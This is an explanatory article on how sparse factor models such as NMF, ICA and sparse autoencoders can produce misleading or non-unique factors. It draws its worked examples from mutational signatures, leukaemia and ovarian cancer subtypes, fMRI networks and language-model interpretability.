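# Misleading sparse factor models in genomics and neuroimaging, and their lessons for interpreting AI systems

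## What is a sparse factor model, and what makes one misleading?

A factor model is a statistical method that summarises a large table of measurements as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or factors. Cancer researchers use factor models to sort tumours by the genes that are active in them, and neuroscientists use them to find brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. AI researchers now apply a closely related method, the sparse autoencoder, to the internal signals of language models. In each field, the calculation produces factors as unnamed lists of numbers. People inspect the lists, name them, and often treat them as real things, such as a disease subtype or a concept inside an AI system.

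A factor model is sparse if it rebuilds each observation from only a few factors, or if each factor has only a few nonzero entries. Researchers like sparse factors because they are easier to interpret. A biologist can make sense of fifty genes but not of five thousand.

### The table and its factors

Suppose a laboratory measures the activity of four genes in three tumour samples. Call this table X.

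| X | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Gene B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gene C | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Gene D | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Two factors reproduce it exactly. One small table, W, holds each gene's weight in each factor, and another, H, holds the amount of each factor in each sample.

| W | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 2 | 0 |
| Gene B | 1 | 0 |
| Gene C | 0 | 3 |
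| Gene D | 1 | 1 |

| H | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry of X is the gene's weight on a factor times the sample's amount of that factor, summed over the factors. Gene D in sample 3 is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Calculating every entry this way gives the matrix product WH. Real measurements contain noise, so the product only approximates the table, and the model is X ≈ WH. The analyst chooses the number of factors, called the rank, before fitting the model. A table of 5,000 genes in 38 samples has 190,000 entries, while a two-factor summary of it needs 10,076.

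The same arithmetic serves very different kinds of data.

| Data | Rows of X | Columns of X | One factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | Genes | Tissue samples | A weighted set of genes (a metagene) |
| Mutation counts | Types of DNA mutation | Tumours | A profile over mutation types (a mutational signature) |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan | Moments during the scan | A brain map (a component) |
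| Neural recordings | Neurons | Short intervals of time | A group of neurons that fire together |
| AI activations | Dimensions of the activation vector | Positions in a text | A direction in activation space (a latent) |

A table of mutation counts usually has 96 rows, one for each class of mutation. There are six possible substitutions of one DNA base for another, and researchers also record the neighbouring base on each side, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 classes (*The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*). For *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million activation vectors from each of several language models. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model computes at one position in a text. They put the text positions in the rows instead of the columns, as fMRI papers often do with time points. This only changes which of the two small tables holds the factors.

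### What each model assumes

Many pairs of W and H can fit a table about equally well, so each method needs a further assumption to choose among them.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of X, W and H to be zero or positive, so factors can only add together and never cancel. The algorithm starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts W and H until the mismatch with X stops shrinking (Devarajan, 2008, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). Because nothing can cancel, many weights end at or near zero, and the factors are often sparse even though the analyst never asked for sparsity. The constraint suits counts and gene activity, which cannot be negative. It suits biological processes that also turn genes down less well, because an NMF factor can capture only the genes that a process turns up (Stein-O'Brien, Arora and colleagues, 2018, *Enter the Matrix*).

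Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a mixture of independent sources. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates this with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different blend of the voices, and ICA aims to recover the voices from the blends alone. This is possible because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, than the signals themselves are. The algorithm therefore searches for combinations of the recordings that are as non-Gaussian as possible. It cannot separate two sources that are both Gaussian. Even in good conditions, ICA cannot determine the sign, scale or order of the sources. ICA does not require sparsity, but it often finds sources that are near zero most of the time and occasionally very large, because such sources are strongly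 non-Gaussian.

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that each observation uses only a few factors from a large set, called the dictionary. The dictionary can contain more factors than the data have dimensions. The factors then overlap, so the same observation can be described in many ways, and the sparsity requirement favours a description with few factors. An influential version came from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) used it to account for how cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to natural images.

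A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does dictionary learning with a small neural network. The case for using it on language models rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. In the standard design that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z of latent activations, most of them zero and none negative. A decoder multiplies each latent activation by that latent's learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises the average of this loss:

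L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. Suppose λ is 0.1 and switching on one more latent at strength 0.5 would cut the error by 0.03. The penalty would rise by 0.05, so training would tend to leave that latent off. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. The dictionaries are large. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activations.

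### Why researchers trusted the factors

Some of the early confidence in NMF came from pictures of faces. In 1999 Lee and Seung, whom Devarajan credits with introducing the method in its modern form, fitted it to 2,429 small photographs of faces and asked for 49 factors. Many of the factors looked like noses, mouths and other parts of a face, although the algorithm had no information about what a face contains. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most and allows negative weights, produced distorted whole faces from the same photographs. Lee and Seung warned that NMF might not learn parts from other sets of images, such as images of objects seen from very different angles. Researchers have repeated the face result more often than the warning. *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* cites the eyes, nose and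 mouth as part of its case for using NMF to extract five mutational signatures from tumour DNA.

Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, gave cancer researchers a more direct reason for confidence in NMF. They ran it on 38 bone marrow samples from leukaemia patients without giving it the diagnoses. Doctors already distinguished acute myelogenous leukaemia (AML) from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), and divided ALL into a B-cell and a T-cell form. With two factors, NMF sorted the samples into one group of 25 ALL cases and another of 11 AML and 2 ALL cases. With three factors, it also separated the B-cell from the T-cell form, and put only two samples in the wrong group. Two other clustering methods were less reliable, because one changed its answer with the number of genes and the other with its random starting point.

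A fourth factor split the B-cell cases again. The same four groups appeared consistently when Brunet and colleagues repeated the fit from different starting points, so the new group counted as robust under their selection rule, but they wrote that its biological significance was unclear. The known diagnoses could confirm three of the groups but not this one, and a researcher looking for new subtypes has no diagnoses to check against. Brunet and colleagues named this as the remaining challenge.

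Some discoveries have held up even though there was no known correct answer to check them against. Smith and colleagues used ICA to extract brain networks from the scans of 36 healthy adults at rest, and matched them to networks that other studies had found active during tasks. *Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence and Novel Findings* reports that the main results were highly reproducible in separately collected scans from the Human Connectome Project, even though the new analysis prepared its input data differently. Researchers can also find the networks without ICA, by picking one brain region and mapping everything that correlates with it. *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks* describes how the two approaches converge on similar maps. One of these networks is the default mode network, a set of regions that is normally active at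 rest and becomes less active when a person has to concentrate.

### How a factor gets its name

Researchers usually name a factor after its largest entries. In gene expression studies, the factors are often called metagenes. Devarajan fitted two to the leukaemia data and found that only 53 of 5,000 genes had a weight of at least 10 in one, and 77 in the other. Biologists compare the weights with databases that list genes by function, and test whether any function turns up more often than expected by chance. This does not always produce a name. In *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, 12 of 30 leukaemia metagenes passed this kind of test, and several of those matched the same broad categories. The paper also had more specific evidence for some metagenes, which corresponded to leukaemias with particular gene fusions. Independent gene sets for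 those fusions supported the match.

Researchers name a mutational signature after its suspected cause. *Parallelized Latent Dirichlet Allocation Provides a Novel Interpretability of Mutation Signatures* gives the example of ultraviolet light, which often changes the DNA base cytosine to thymine. A signature rich in that change therefore suggests exposure to sunlight.

With fMRI, researchers first have to decide which components reflect brain activity. *Dynamic fMRI networks of human emotion* reports six components and judges four to be signal and two to be noise. Researchers then compare each map with published brain atlases. Because the labels are ambiguous, *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* presents software that measures the overlap with several atlases at once. In *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale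 brain network nomenclature*, a committee of specialists advises against labelling a map with only an idiosyncratic cognitive term.

AI researchers read the passages of text on which a latent is most active, or have a language model read them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of each latent from such passages. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds as plausible as the others. Cunningham and colleagues also removed a latent that responded to apostrophes from the model's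 activations. This mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s", as one would expect if the model uses that latent's direction to write words like "let's".

### Four errors

A low reconstruction error shows that the factors together summarise the data well. They can do this even if no single factor corresponds to anything a researcher would want to name. A factor can mislead in four ways, which call for different checks.

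*The factor changes between fits.* NMF, ICA and SAEs normally start from random values, so a second run on the same data can produce different factors. A researcher who runs the model only once will not notice. Researchers can check for this by repeating the fit with a new random starting point, or seed, and then attempting a replication, which means looking for the same factor in a fresh fit to independently collected data.

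*The penalty created the factor's shape.* A penalty here means any term or constraint that favors some solutions over others, including NMF's ban on negative numbers. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues applied several methods to gene expression in 12 brain tissues from seven donors. ICA gave one factor that was strongly positive for one donor and strongly negative for another. NMF cannot express that contrast in a single factor, so it gave each of the two donors a separate one. The donors did differ, but the method determined whether the difference appeared as one factor or two. Anyone who counted the NMF factors as separate biological processes would be mistaking an effect of the constraint for a biological distinction. Refitting with a different penalty helps to reveal this.

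*There was no such structure in the data.* An analyst who sets NMF to find five factors will get five, even from a table of random numbers, and some may have a few large entries that make them easy to label. To find out how often this happens, researchers apply the same method to a null model, which is data or a system built to lack the structure. If the null model yields factors that look just as convincing, the appearance of the original factors is not evidence that the structure exists.

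*The structure is real, but its cause is misnamed.* Stein-O'Brien and colleagues review an ICA study of 198 bladder cancers that found both biological factors and factors caused by sample processing. Suppose one hospital had handled all the aggressive tumours and another all the mild ones. A factor for the difference in handling would correlate perfectly with aggressiveness. It could reappear on every refit, and researchers might well name it after a disease process. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues note that factorization cannot correct for a complete overlap between a technical artefact and a biological condition. Separating the two requires evidence about the cause that does not come from the data used to fit the factor.

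## Why can the same data yield different factors?

Two runs of a factor model on the same table can return different factors even when both have worked correctly, because many pairs of W and H often reproduce the table equally well. Statisticians call factors identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one solution, ignoring the factors' order and scale. They ignore scale because doubling every weight in a factor and halving its amounts leaves the reproduced table unchanged.

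### Many pairs fit the same table

The ambiguity follows from a short piece of algebra, which Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, use to introduce the problem. Let Q be any square matrix that has an inverse, Q⁻¹. Multiplying Q by Q⁻¹ gives the identity matrix, which leaves other matrices unchanged, so it can go between W and H without altering their product:

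WH = W(QQ⁻¹)H = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

The columns of WQ are new factors, each a mixture of the old ones. Q⁻¹H holds new amounts that exactly compensate for the change, so the reconstructed table and its error stay the same. With no further constraint, infinitely many choices of Q give equally good answers. NMF allows only those for which WQ and Q⁻¹H contain no negative numbers. This sometimes removes every alternative, but in other cases infinitely many remain.

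Donoho and Stodden described this geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). Each sample is a point in space, with one coordinate per measurement, and each factor defines a ray from the origin. Adding nonnegative amounts of the factors can produce exactly the points in the cone between these rays, so the factors fit the data exactly if their cone contains all the samples. A wider cone around the same samples also fits. The only limit is that the factors cannot have negative entries, which confines the cone to the region where every coordinate is zero or positive. If there is room between the samples and the boundary of that region, many different cones can fit.

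### A worked example

Suppose two processes cause mutations in a tissue, and a laboratory counts three types of mutation. Process 1 produces the three types in the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and process 2 produces them in the proportions (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). These are the true factors. Tumour 1 got 70% of its mutations from process 1 and 30% from process 2. Tumour 2 got 40% from process 1 and 60% from process 2. Without noise, their profiles are:

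Tumour 1: 0.7 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.45, 0.3, 0.25)

Tumour 2: 0.4 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4)

The laboratory sees only these two profiles. At least four pairs of factors reproduce them exactly.

| Pair | First factor | Second factor | Mix in tumour 1 | Mix in tumour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
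| Closer together | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 83% / 17% | 33% / 67% |
| With zeros | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 64% / 36% | 43% / 57% |
| The tumours themselves | (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The mix in the second row comes from solving an equation. If a is the first factor's share of tumour 1, the first mutation type requires 0.5a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.45, so a is 5/6, or about 83%. The same share fits the other two types. The matrix Q that converts the true factors into this pair has 0.8 on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, so each new factor is 80% one true factor and 20% the other. For the pair with zeros, Q has 1.2 on its diagonal and −0.2 elsewhere. Q may contain negative numbers as long as the resulting factors and amounts do not.

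These pairs would lead to different biological conclusions. The last row implies that each tumour had a single cause, when in fact both processes were active in both tumours.

There are infinitely many other solutions. If each factor's entries add up to one, every possible factor has the form (t, 0.3, 0.7 − t), with t between 0 and 0.7. Tumour 1 has t = 0.45 and tumour 2 has t = 0.30, so any pair of factors works if one has t of at least 0.45 and the other has t of at most 0.30. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) explain in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that every two-factor problem reduces to a pair of nested line segments. The data span the inner segment, which here runs from 0.30 to 0.45. The outer segment contains every possible factor without negative entries, and here it runs from 0 to 0.7. The solution is unique only if the two segments coincide.

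A penalty will pick one of these solutions, but not necessarily the true one. If it rewards zeros in the factors, it selects (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), although the true factors have no zeros. A researcher might then report that process 1 never causes the third type of mutation, when 10% of its mutations are of that type.

A minimum-volume penalty goes to the opposite extreme, favouring factors that lie close together around the data. MuSiCal, a program for extracting mutational signatures, uses a penalty of this kind. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) measures volume by the determinant of WᵀW. For two factors, the square root of this determinant is twice the area of the triangle they form with the origin. In the example, the area is proportional to the difference between the two values of t, which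 is 0.7 for the pair with zeros, 0.5 for the true factors and 0.15 for the tumours themselves. Minimising the volume therefore gives the tumours as the factors.

The result also depends on which of the two tables the sparsity penalty applies to. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies SAEs that limit how many latents are active at once, which makes the amounts sparse instead of the factors. Applied to the two tumours, that rule would also select the tumours themselves as the factors, because each tumour would then need only one. Two sparse methods can therefore pick solutions at opposite ends of the range.

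### When NMF has only one answer

Whether an NMF solution is unique depends on the zeros in the true factors and amounts. Suppose factor 1 is positive everywhere that factor 2 is positive. One can then subtract a little of factor 2 from factor 1 without going below zero, and compensate by increasing the amount of factor 2 in the samples that contain factor 1. The fit stays exact, but factor 1 has changed. The amounts can be altered in the same way if factor 1 is present in every sample that contains factor 2.

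Gillis and Rajkó show that a pair of factors is unique exactly when each factor has a positive entry where the other has a zero, and the same is true of their amounts across the samples. The two tumours meet neither condition. The four-gene table used earlier to introduce W and H meets both, because gene A belongs only to factor 1 and gene C only to factor 2, while sample 1 contains only factor 1 and sample 2 only factor 2. No other pair of nonnegative factors reproduces that table. They also show that when there are more than two factors, some can be unique while others are not, so if one factor is ambiguous, the rest need not be.

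Donoho and Stodden gave conditions under which any exact NMF with the right number of factors recovers the true parts, whatever that number is. They stated the conditions for images made of movable parts. Each image must be a sum of nonnegative parts, each part in each of its positions must have a pixel that nothing else lights up, and the collection must contain every combination of positions.

They tested the theory on 256 small pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but several also contained a faint copy of the torso. The torso was the one feature that violated the theory's conditions, because it appeared in every picture. Each limb is always in exactly one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four positions of one limb reproduces the pictures just as well as making the torso a separate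 factor. A biological process that is active in every sample could blend into other factors in the same way.

Researchers cannot obtain tumours with every combination of causes, but other conditions for identifying the factors do not require this. One is that the data contain a pure sample of each factor. Fu and colleagues describe how this helps in satellite imaging, where some pixels show only one material, such as water or soil. These pure pixels lie at the corners of the data cloud, and algorithms can search for them.

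Pure samples are not always necessary. With three factors, each sample can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent pure samples. The samples are *sufficiently scattered* if the area they span contains the circle that touches all three sides, and extends slightly beyond it. No sample has to be at a corner, but some must lie on each side, so each factor must be completely absent from some samples.

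According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), ordinary NMF has a unique solution if both the factors and the amounts are sufficiently scattered. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, if a minimum-volume penalty is added and there is no noise, it is enough for the amounts to be sufficiently scattered. With two factors, the amounts are sufficiently scattered exactly when there are pure samples. The minimum-volume penalty failed on the two tumours because neither was pure.

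These conditions are hard to use as a safeguard because they concern the true factors and amounts, which the researcher does not know. Gillis and Rajkó note that even for a known table, there is no efficient general way to check whether it is sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can have a unique answer under one fitting criterion but not under another.

An analysis of 1,683 news articles about five stories shows how this ambiguity can mislead. A method designed to give a unique answer produced one list of words for each story, including a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas. A standard topic model with no known guarantee of a unique answer scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal across several topics. This is one chosen example. Readers could see the mixing because the stories were familiar, but mixed gene sets would be harder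 to recognise.

### Conditions for ICA and sparse dictionaries

ICA removes the ambiguity by assuming that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Independence alone is not enough, because two independent Gaussian signals of equal strength form a round cloud on a scatter plot. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. Two independent signals spread evenly between fixed limits fill a square instead, and its corners show how far it has been rotated. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026), the rotation corresponds to Q, since rotating standard Gaussian sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

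If at most one source is Gaussian and there is no noise, the independent sources are identifiable. Forré also proves a version that allows Gaussian noise in the measurements, provided no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Real sources may be only slightly non-Gaussian. *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that with the sample sizes typical of brain imaging and gene expression, such sources can behave as if they were Gaussian. ICA still returns components for them, but random fluctuations in the data determine what those components look like.

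ICA's independence assumption rules out some data that suit NMF. In the stick-figure pictures, a limb in one position cannot also be in another, so the parts are not independent. Donoho and Stodden point out that ICA's model does not apply to pictures like these.

When a sparse dictionary has more directions than the data have dimensions, even the sparsest description of a point may not be unique. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The point (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both descriptions use two directions, so limiting descriptions to two directions doesn't rule out either one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore require the *spark condition*, which means that no two different descriptions using at most k directions each may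 produce the same observation. Equivalently, no direction in any set of 2k may be a combination of the others.

Given that condition and enough samples, only one sparse dictionary fits the data. One of Hillar and Sommer's theorems requires k + 1 random samples from every combination of k directions. A dictionary of 10 directions with two active at a time has 45 combinations, so 135 samples are enough. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, which allows more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. They trained these SAEs on only 512 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

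The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary one, so an SAE trained on far fewer could still have a unique answer. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove that some or all of the true directions can be recoverable from noisy data, even when the data contain far fewer combinations or the analyst asks for too many directions. But it is hard to tell whether a particular dictionary qualifies, because checking the spark condition is computationally intractable in general. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which makes this point, also describes a uniqueness result for SAEs. That result assumes perfect reconstruction, but all the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a small language model left some reconstruction error.

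Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs with unlimited data are sure to produce almost the same directions and latent activations, apart from order and sign. In practice, SAEs trained from different seeds often disagree. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, even though the directions are the same. They give conditions under which both the directions and the activations are nearly unique: the reconstruction error is low, latents that are active together point in sufficiently different directions, and no two latents always occur together.

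The best-scoring solution can be wrong even when it is unique. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) studies a penalty on the sum of absolute values, the same type used in the standard SAE loss. It gives an example in which the true dictionary scores better than all nearby dictionaries but a quite different one scores better still, so even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong dictionary.

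### Why sparse methods can be unstable

Sparsity can also make a method sensitive to small changes in the data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved this in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) for the Lasso, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of given features and penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. They extended the result to sparse learning algorithms in general in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012).

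Their theorem concerns *uniform stability*, which measures how much an algorithm's error on a test point can change when it is retrained with one sample removed. The stability bound is an upper limit on this change for any training data, removed sample and test point. For ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of training samples, m, grows. The Lasso's bound does not shrink, and is always at least as large as the worst error the Lasso could make with half as many features.

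The proof uses duplicated features. Suppose a dataset contains two identical copies of a feature, and a good prediction requires their weights to sum to 2. The Lasso's penalty is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1), so the penalty doesn't determine which of these it selects. Ridge regression's penalties are 4, 4 and 2, so it always selects (1, 1).

Now add one sample in which the first copy is zero, the second is large and the outcome is zero. The weights (2, 0) predict this sample perfectly and still fit all the others. Without this sample, (0, 2) is as good a solution as (2, 0), and the Lasso may return it. The weights (0, 2) would give a badly wrong prediction for the omitted sample. This can happen however many other samples there are.

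The theorem describes the worst case, not how often such reversals occur in ordinary data. Exact duplicates are rare, although genes that rise and fall together come close. The definition also compares prediction errors, not the choice of features. If the two copies are identical in the test data as well, (2, 0) and (0, 2) make the same predictions. A switch between them would count as perfectly stable, even though it would change a biologist's answer about which gene mattered. The theorem also doesn't predict how often the factors from NMF and SAEs will change between fits, because those methods learn their factors, whereas the Lasso chooses among features that have already been measured.

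*On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves that the amounts in a sparse solution remain stable when the dictionary changes slightly, provided that every active direction has an amount clearly different from zero and every inactive direction is far from becoming active. Near-duplicate directions violate this requirement because a tiny change can make one replace the other.

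### What more data can and cannot cure

More data helps when the problem is due to chance. Measurement noise averages out, a slightly non-Gaussian source can be distinguished from a Gaussian one, and rare combinations of factors begin to appear. But no amount of data can separate two sources that are exactly Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues' definition also assumes unlimited data, so an SAE that does not meet it would not improve with a larger training set.

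In the worked example, adding more tumours of the same kind would not narrow the choice of factors. If the laboratory added ten thousand tumours, each with between 40% and 70% of its mutations from process 1, their profiles would all lie between the first two, and every pair of factors in the table would still fit exactly. A single unusual tumour, with 90% of its mutations from process 1, would be more useful. Its profile would be (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), which rules out (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the first factor.

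If the data included one pure tumour for each process, the minimum-volume penalty would select the true factors. A penalty that rewards zeros in the factors would still select (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), however many tumours the laboratory collected. A second laboratory using the same penalty on new patients would find the same wrong factors, and researchers might take the agreement as confirmation. To find the error, someone would have to expose cells to process 1 alone and count the mutations.

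## Do the cancer subtypes found by NMF hold up in other patients?

High-grade serous ovarian cancer is the most common and most aggressive kind of ovarian cancer. In 2011 the Cancer Genome Atlas, a US project that mapped the molecular changes in thousands of tumours, used NMF to divide it into four subtypes, which the project named mesenchymal, proliferative, immunoreactive and differentiated. The labels came into wide use, as Way, Rudd and colleagues (2016) note in *Comprehensive Cross-Population Analysis of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*. If the four subtypes are features of the disease, separate fits to data from other patients should find them again.

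### How researchers choose the number of subtypes

NMF divides tumours into as many groups as the analyst requests, so researchers need some way to pick the number. A common choice is *consensus clustering*, which repeats the analysis many times and measures how consistently it puts the same tumours together. Brunet and colleagues used an NMF version in their leukaemia study. It works as follows:

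1. Fit NMF with k factors from a random start. Put each tumour in the group of whichever factor has the largest amount in that tumour.
2. For every pair of tumours, record 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not.
3. Repeat from many random starts and average the records. The resulting table is the consensus matrix.
4. Subtract each average from 1 to get a distance, so that two tumours that always land together have a distance of 0. Build a tree by joining the closest tumours first, then the closest groups.
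5. Note the height at which each pair first joins in the tree. The *cophenetic coefficient* is the correlation, over all pairs, between these heights and the original distances.

Suppose NMF with two factors always groups tumours A and B together and always separates D from them. C is grouped with D in 60% of runs and with A and B in the other 40%. The distances are then 0 between A and B, 0.4 between C and D, 0.6 between C and either A or B, and 1 between D and either A or B. The tree joins A to B at height 0, C to D at 0.4, and the two pairs at 0.8, the average of the four remaining distances. Because the tree gives a height of 0.8 to pairs whose distances are 0.6 or 1, the coefficient is only 0.88. If C had been grouped with D in every run, it would be 1.

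Researchers calculate the coefficient for several values of k. Some choose the value with the highest coefficient, and others choose a later peak, as John, Watson and colleagues (2020) describe in *M3C*. *M3C* also describes an older version of consensus clustering, by Monti and colleagues, in which each run leaves out some of the patients. In that version, the consensus for two patients is the number of runs that grouped them together divided by the number of runs that included both.

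Both versions measure how consistently a method sorts one set of patients. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* (Frigyesi and Höglund, 2008) raised the further objection that the number of factors need not equal the number of patient groups. With two factors, some tumours may contain only the first, some only the second, some both and some neither, which makes four groups. Assigning each tumour to its largest factor hides the last two groups. For 34 samples of brain tumours and normal brain, Frigyesi and Höglund settled on eight factors but only four to seven groups.

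The assignment also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the four-gene table used earlier, sample 3 contains 2 units of factor 1 and 1 unit of factor 2, so it is assigned to factor 1. Dividing factor 2's weights by 3 and multiplying its amounts by 3 would fit the data equally well, but sample 3 would then contain 3 units of factor 2 and move to factor 2's group.

Yang and Seoighe (2016), in *Impact of the Choice of Normalization Method on Molecular Cancer Class Discovery*, tested eight ways of scaling NMF factors on cancer data with known labels. The rule they recommend sets the largest weight in each factor to 1. It raised accuracy on the three leukaemia types from 95.6% to 100%. For breast tumours grouped by their microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), it raised the groups' agreement with oestrogen receptor status from 58% to 73%.

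The rule did not always help. On the brain samples, it lowered accuracy from 94% to 91% until Yang and Seoighe also filtered out uninformative genes. On 34 medulloblastomas, a childhood brain tumour, no scaling rule did better than 62%. Putting all 34 in a single group would have scored 74%, because 25 were of the same type. Scaling can also change the apparent number of subtypes. Without scaling, the coefficient for the brain samples supported either two groups or four, and with the recommended rule and filter it supported four.

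### Refitting the ovarian subtypes in five cohorts

There were already reasons to doubt the four ovarian subtypes. The Cancer Genome Atlas and an earlier Australian study had both left out tumours that were hard to classify, about 8–15% of the total. A reanalysis of the Atlas data had found that over 80% of the tumours could belong to more than one subtype.

Way and colleagues kept the tumours that were hard to classify and clustered each of five cohorts separately: 499 tumours from the Atlas, 379 from the Mayo Clinic, 256 from Japan, 242 from Australia and 185 from another American study. They used both NMF and k-means, a simpler method that assigns each tumour to the nearest of k centres. For every cluster, they scored each of 10,930 genes by how much its activity in the cluster differed from its activity in the cohort's other tumours. They then correlated these scores between cohorts.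 The table shows the range of correlations between matching k-means clusters in the four largest cohorts.

| Cluster | Two requested | Three requested | Four requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenchymal-like | 0.62–0.81 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Proliferative-like | 0.62–0.81 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Third cluster | | 0.65–0.77 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Fourth cluster | | | 0.61–0.75 |

The mesenchymal-like and proliferative-like clusters appeared in all four cohorts, however many clusters Way and colleagues requested. With three clusters, most of the immunoreactive and differentiated tumours fell into the same one, including 75 of the 95 immunoreactive tumours and 106 of the 128 differentiated ones in the Atlas data. A fourth cluster separated the two types, but the resulting clusters matched less well across cohorts. Way and colleagues concluded that the data support two or three subtypes rather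 than four.

The correlations in the table support this only modestly. They are lower for two clusters than for three, and not much higher than for the weakest clusters when there are four. The two entries for two clusters also come from a single comparison, because the second cluster is every tumour outside the first. Way and colleagues also relied on the non-matching clusters, which should have opposite patterns of gene activity. This opposition was clearer with two or three clusters than with four.

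As a control, they shuffled each gene's values among the patients in a cohort, which destroys any relationship between genes. Clustering still produced groups with contrasting gene activity inside each cohort, but the groups no longer matched across cohorts. Clustering alone therefore does not explain the matches in the real data, though they could still arise without separate subtypes. If tumours vary continuously, for instance in how much normal tissue each sample contains, splitting that continuum at the same point in every cohort would also produce matching clusters.

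The cohort of 185 tumours matched none of the others. With two clusters, its correlations with them ranged from −0.08 to 0.24. Way and colleagues suspected contaminated RNA or wrongly graded tumours but could not establish the cause. Other researchers had nevertheless found the usual subtypes in this cohort by applying a classifier trained on different patients. *Deregulation of MYCN, LIN28B and LET7* (2011) reports four subtypes in 185 tumours from the National Cancer Institute, apparently this same cohort. Such a classifier has to put each new tumour into one of the subtypes it was trained on, so it would report four subtypes even in patients for whom a fresh fit would find something else.

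An earlier result had seemed to favour four subtypes over three. When the Atlas researchers applied NMF to the Australian tumours, the cophenetic coefficient dropped at three clusters and recovered at four. But they had included 18 borderline tumours, which are a different disease with low malignant potential. The Australian study had already found that these tumours had a distinct pattern of gene activity. Way and colleagues reproduced the drop with the borderline tumours included, but removing them raised the coefficient at three clusters. Including them had therefore helped make four subtypes look better than three. In the Atlas's own tumours, the coefficient was higher at two and three clusters than at four.

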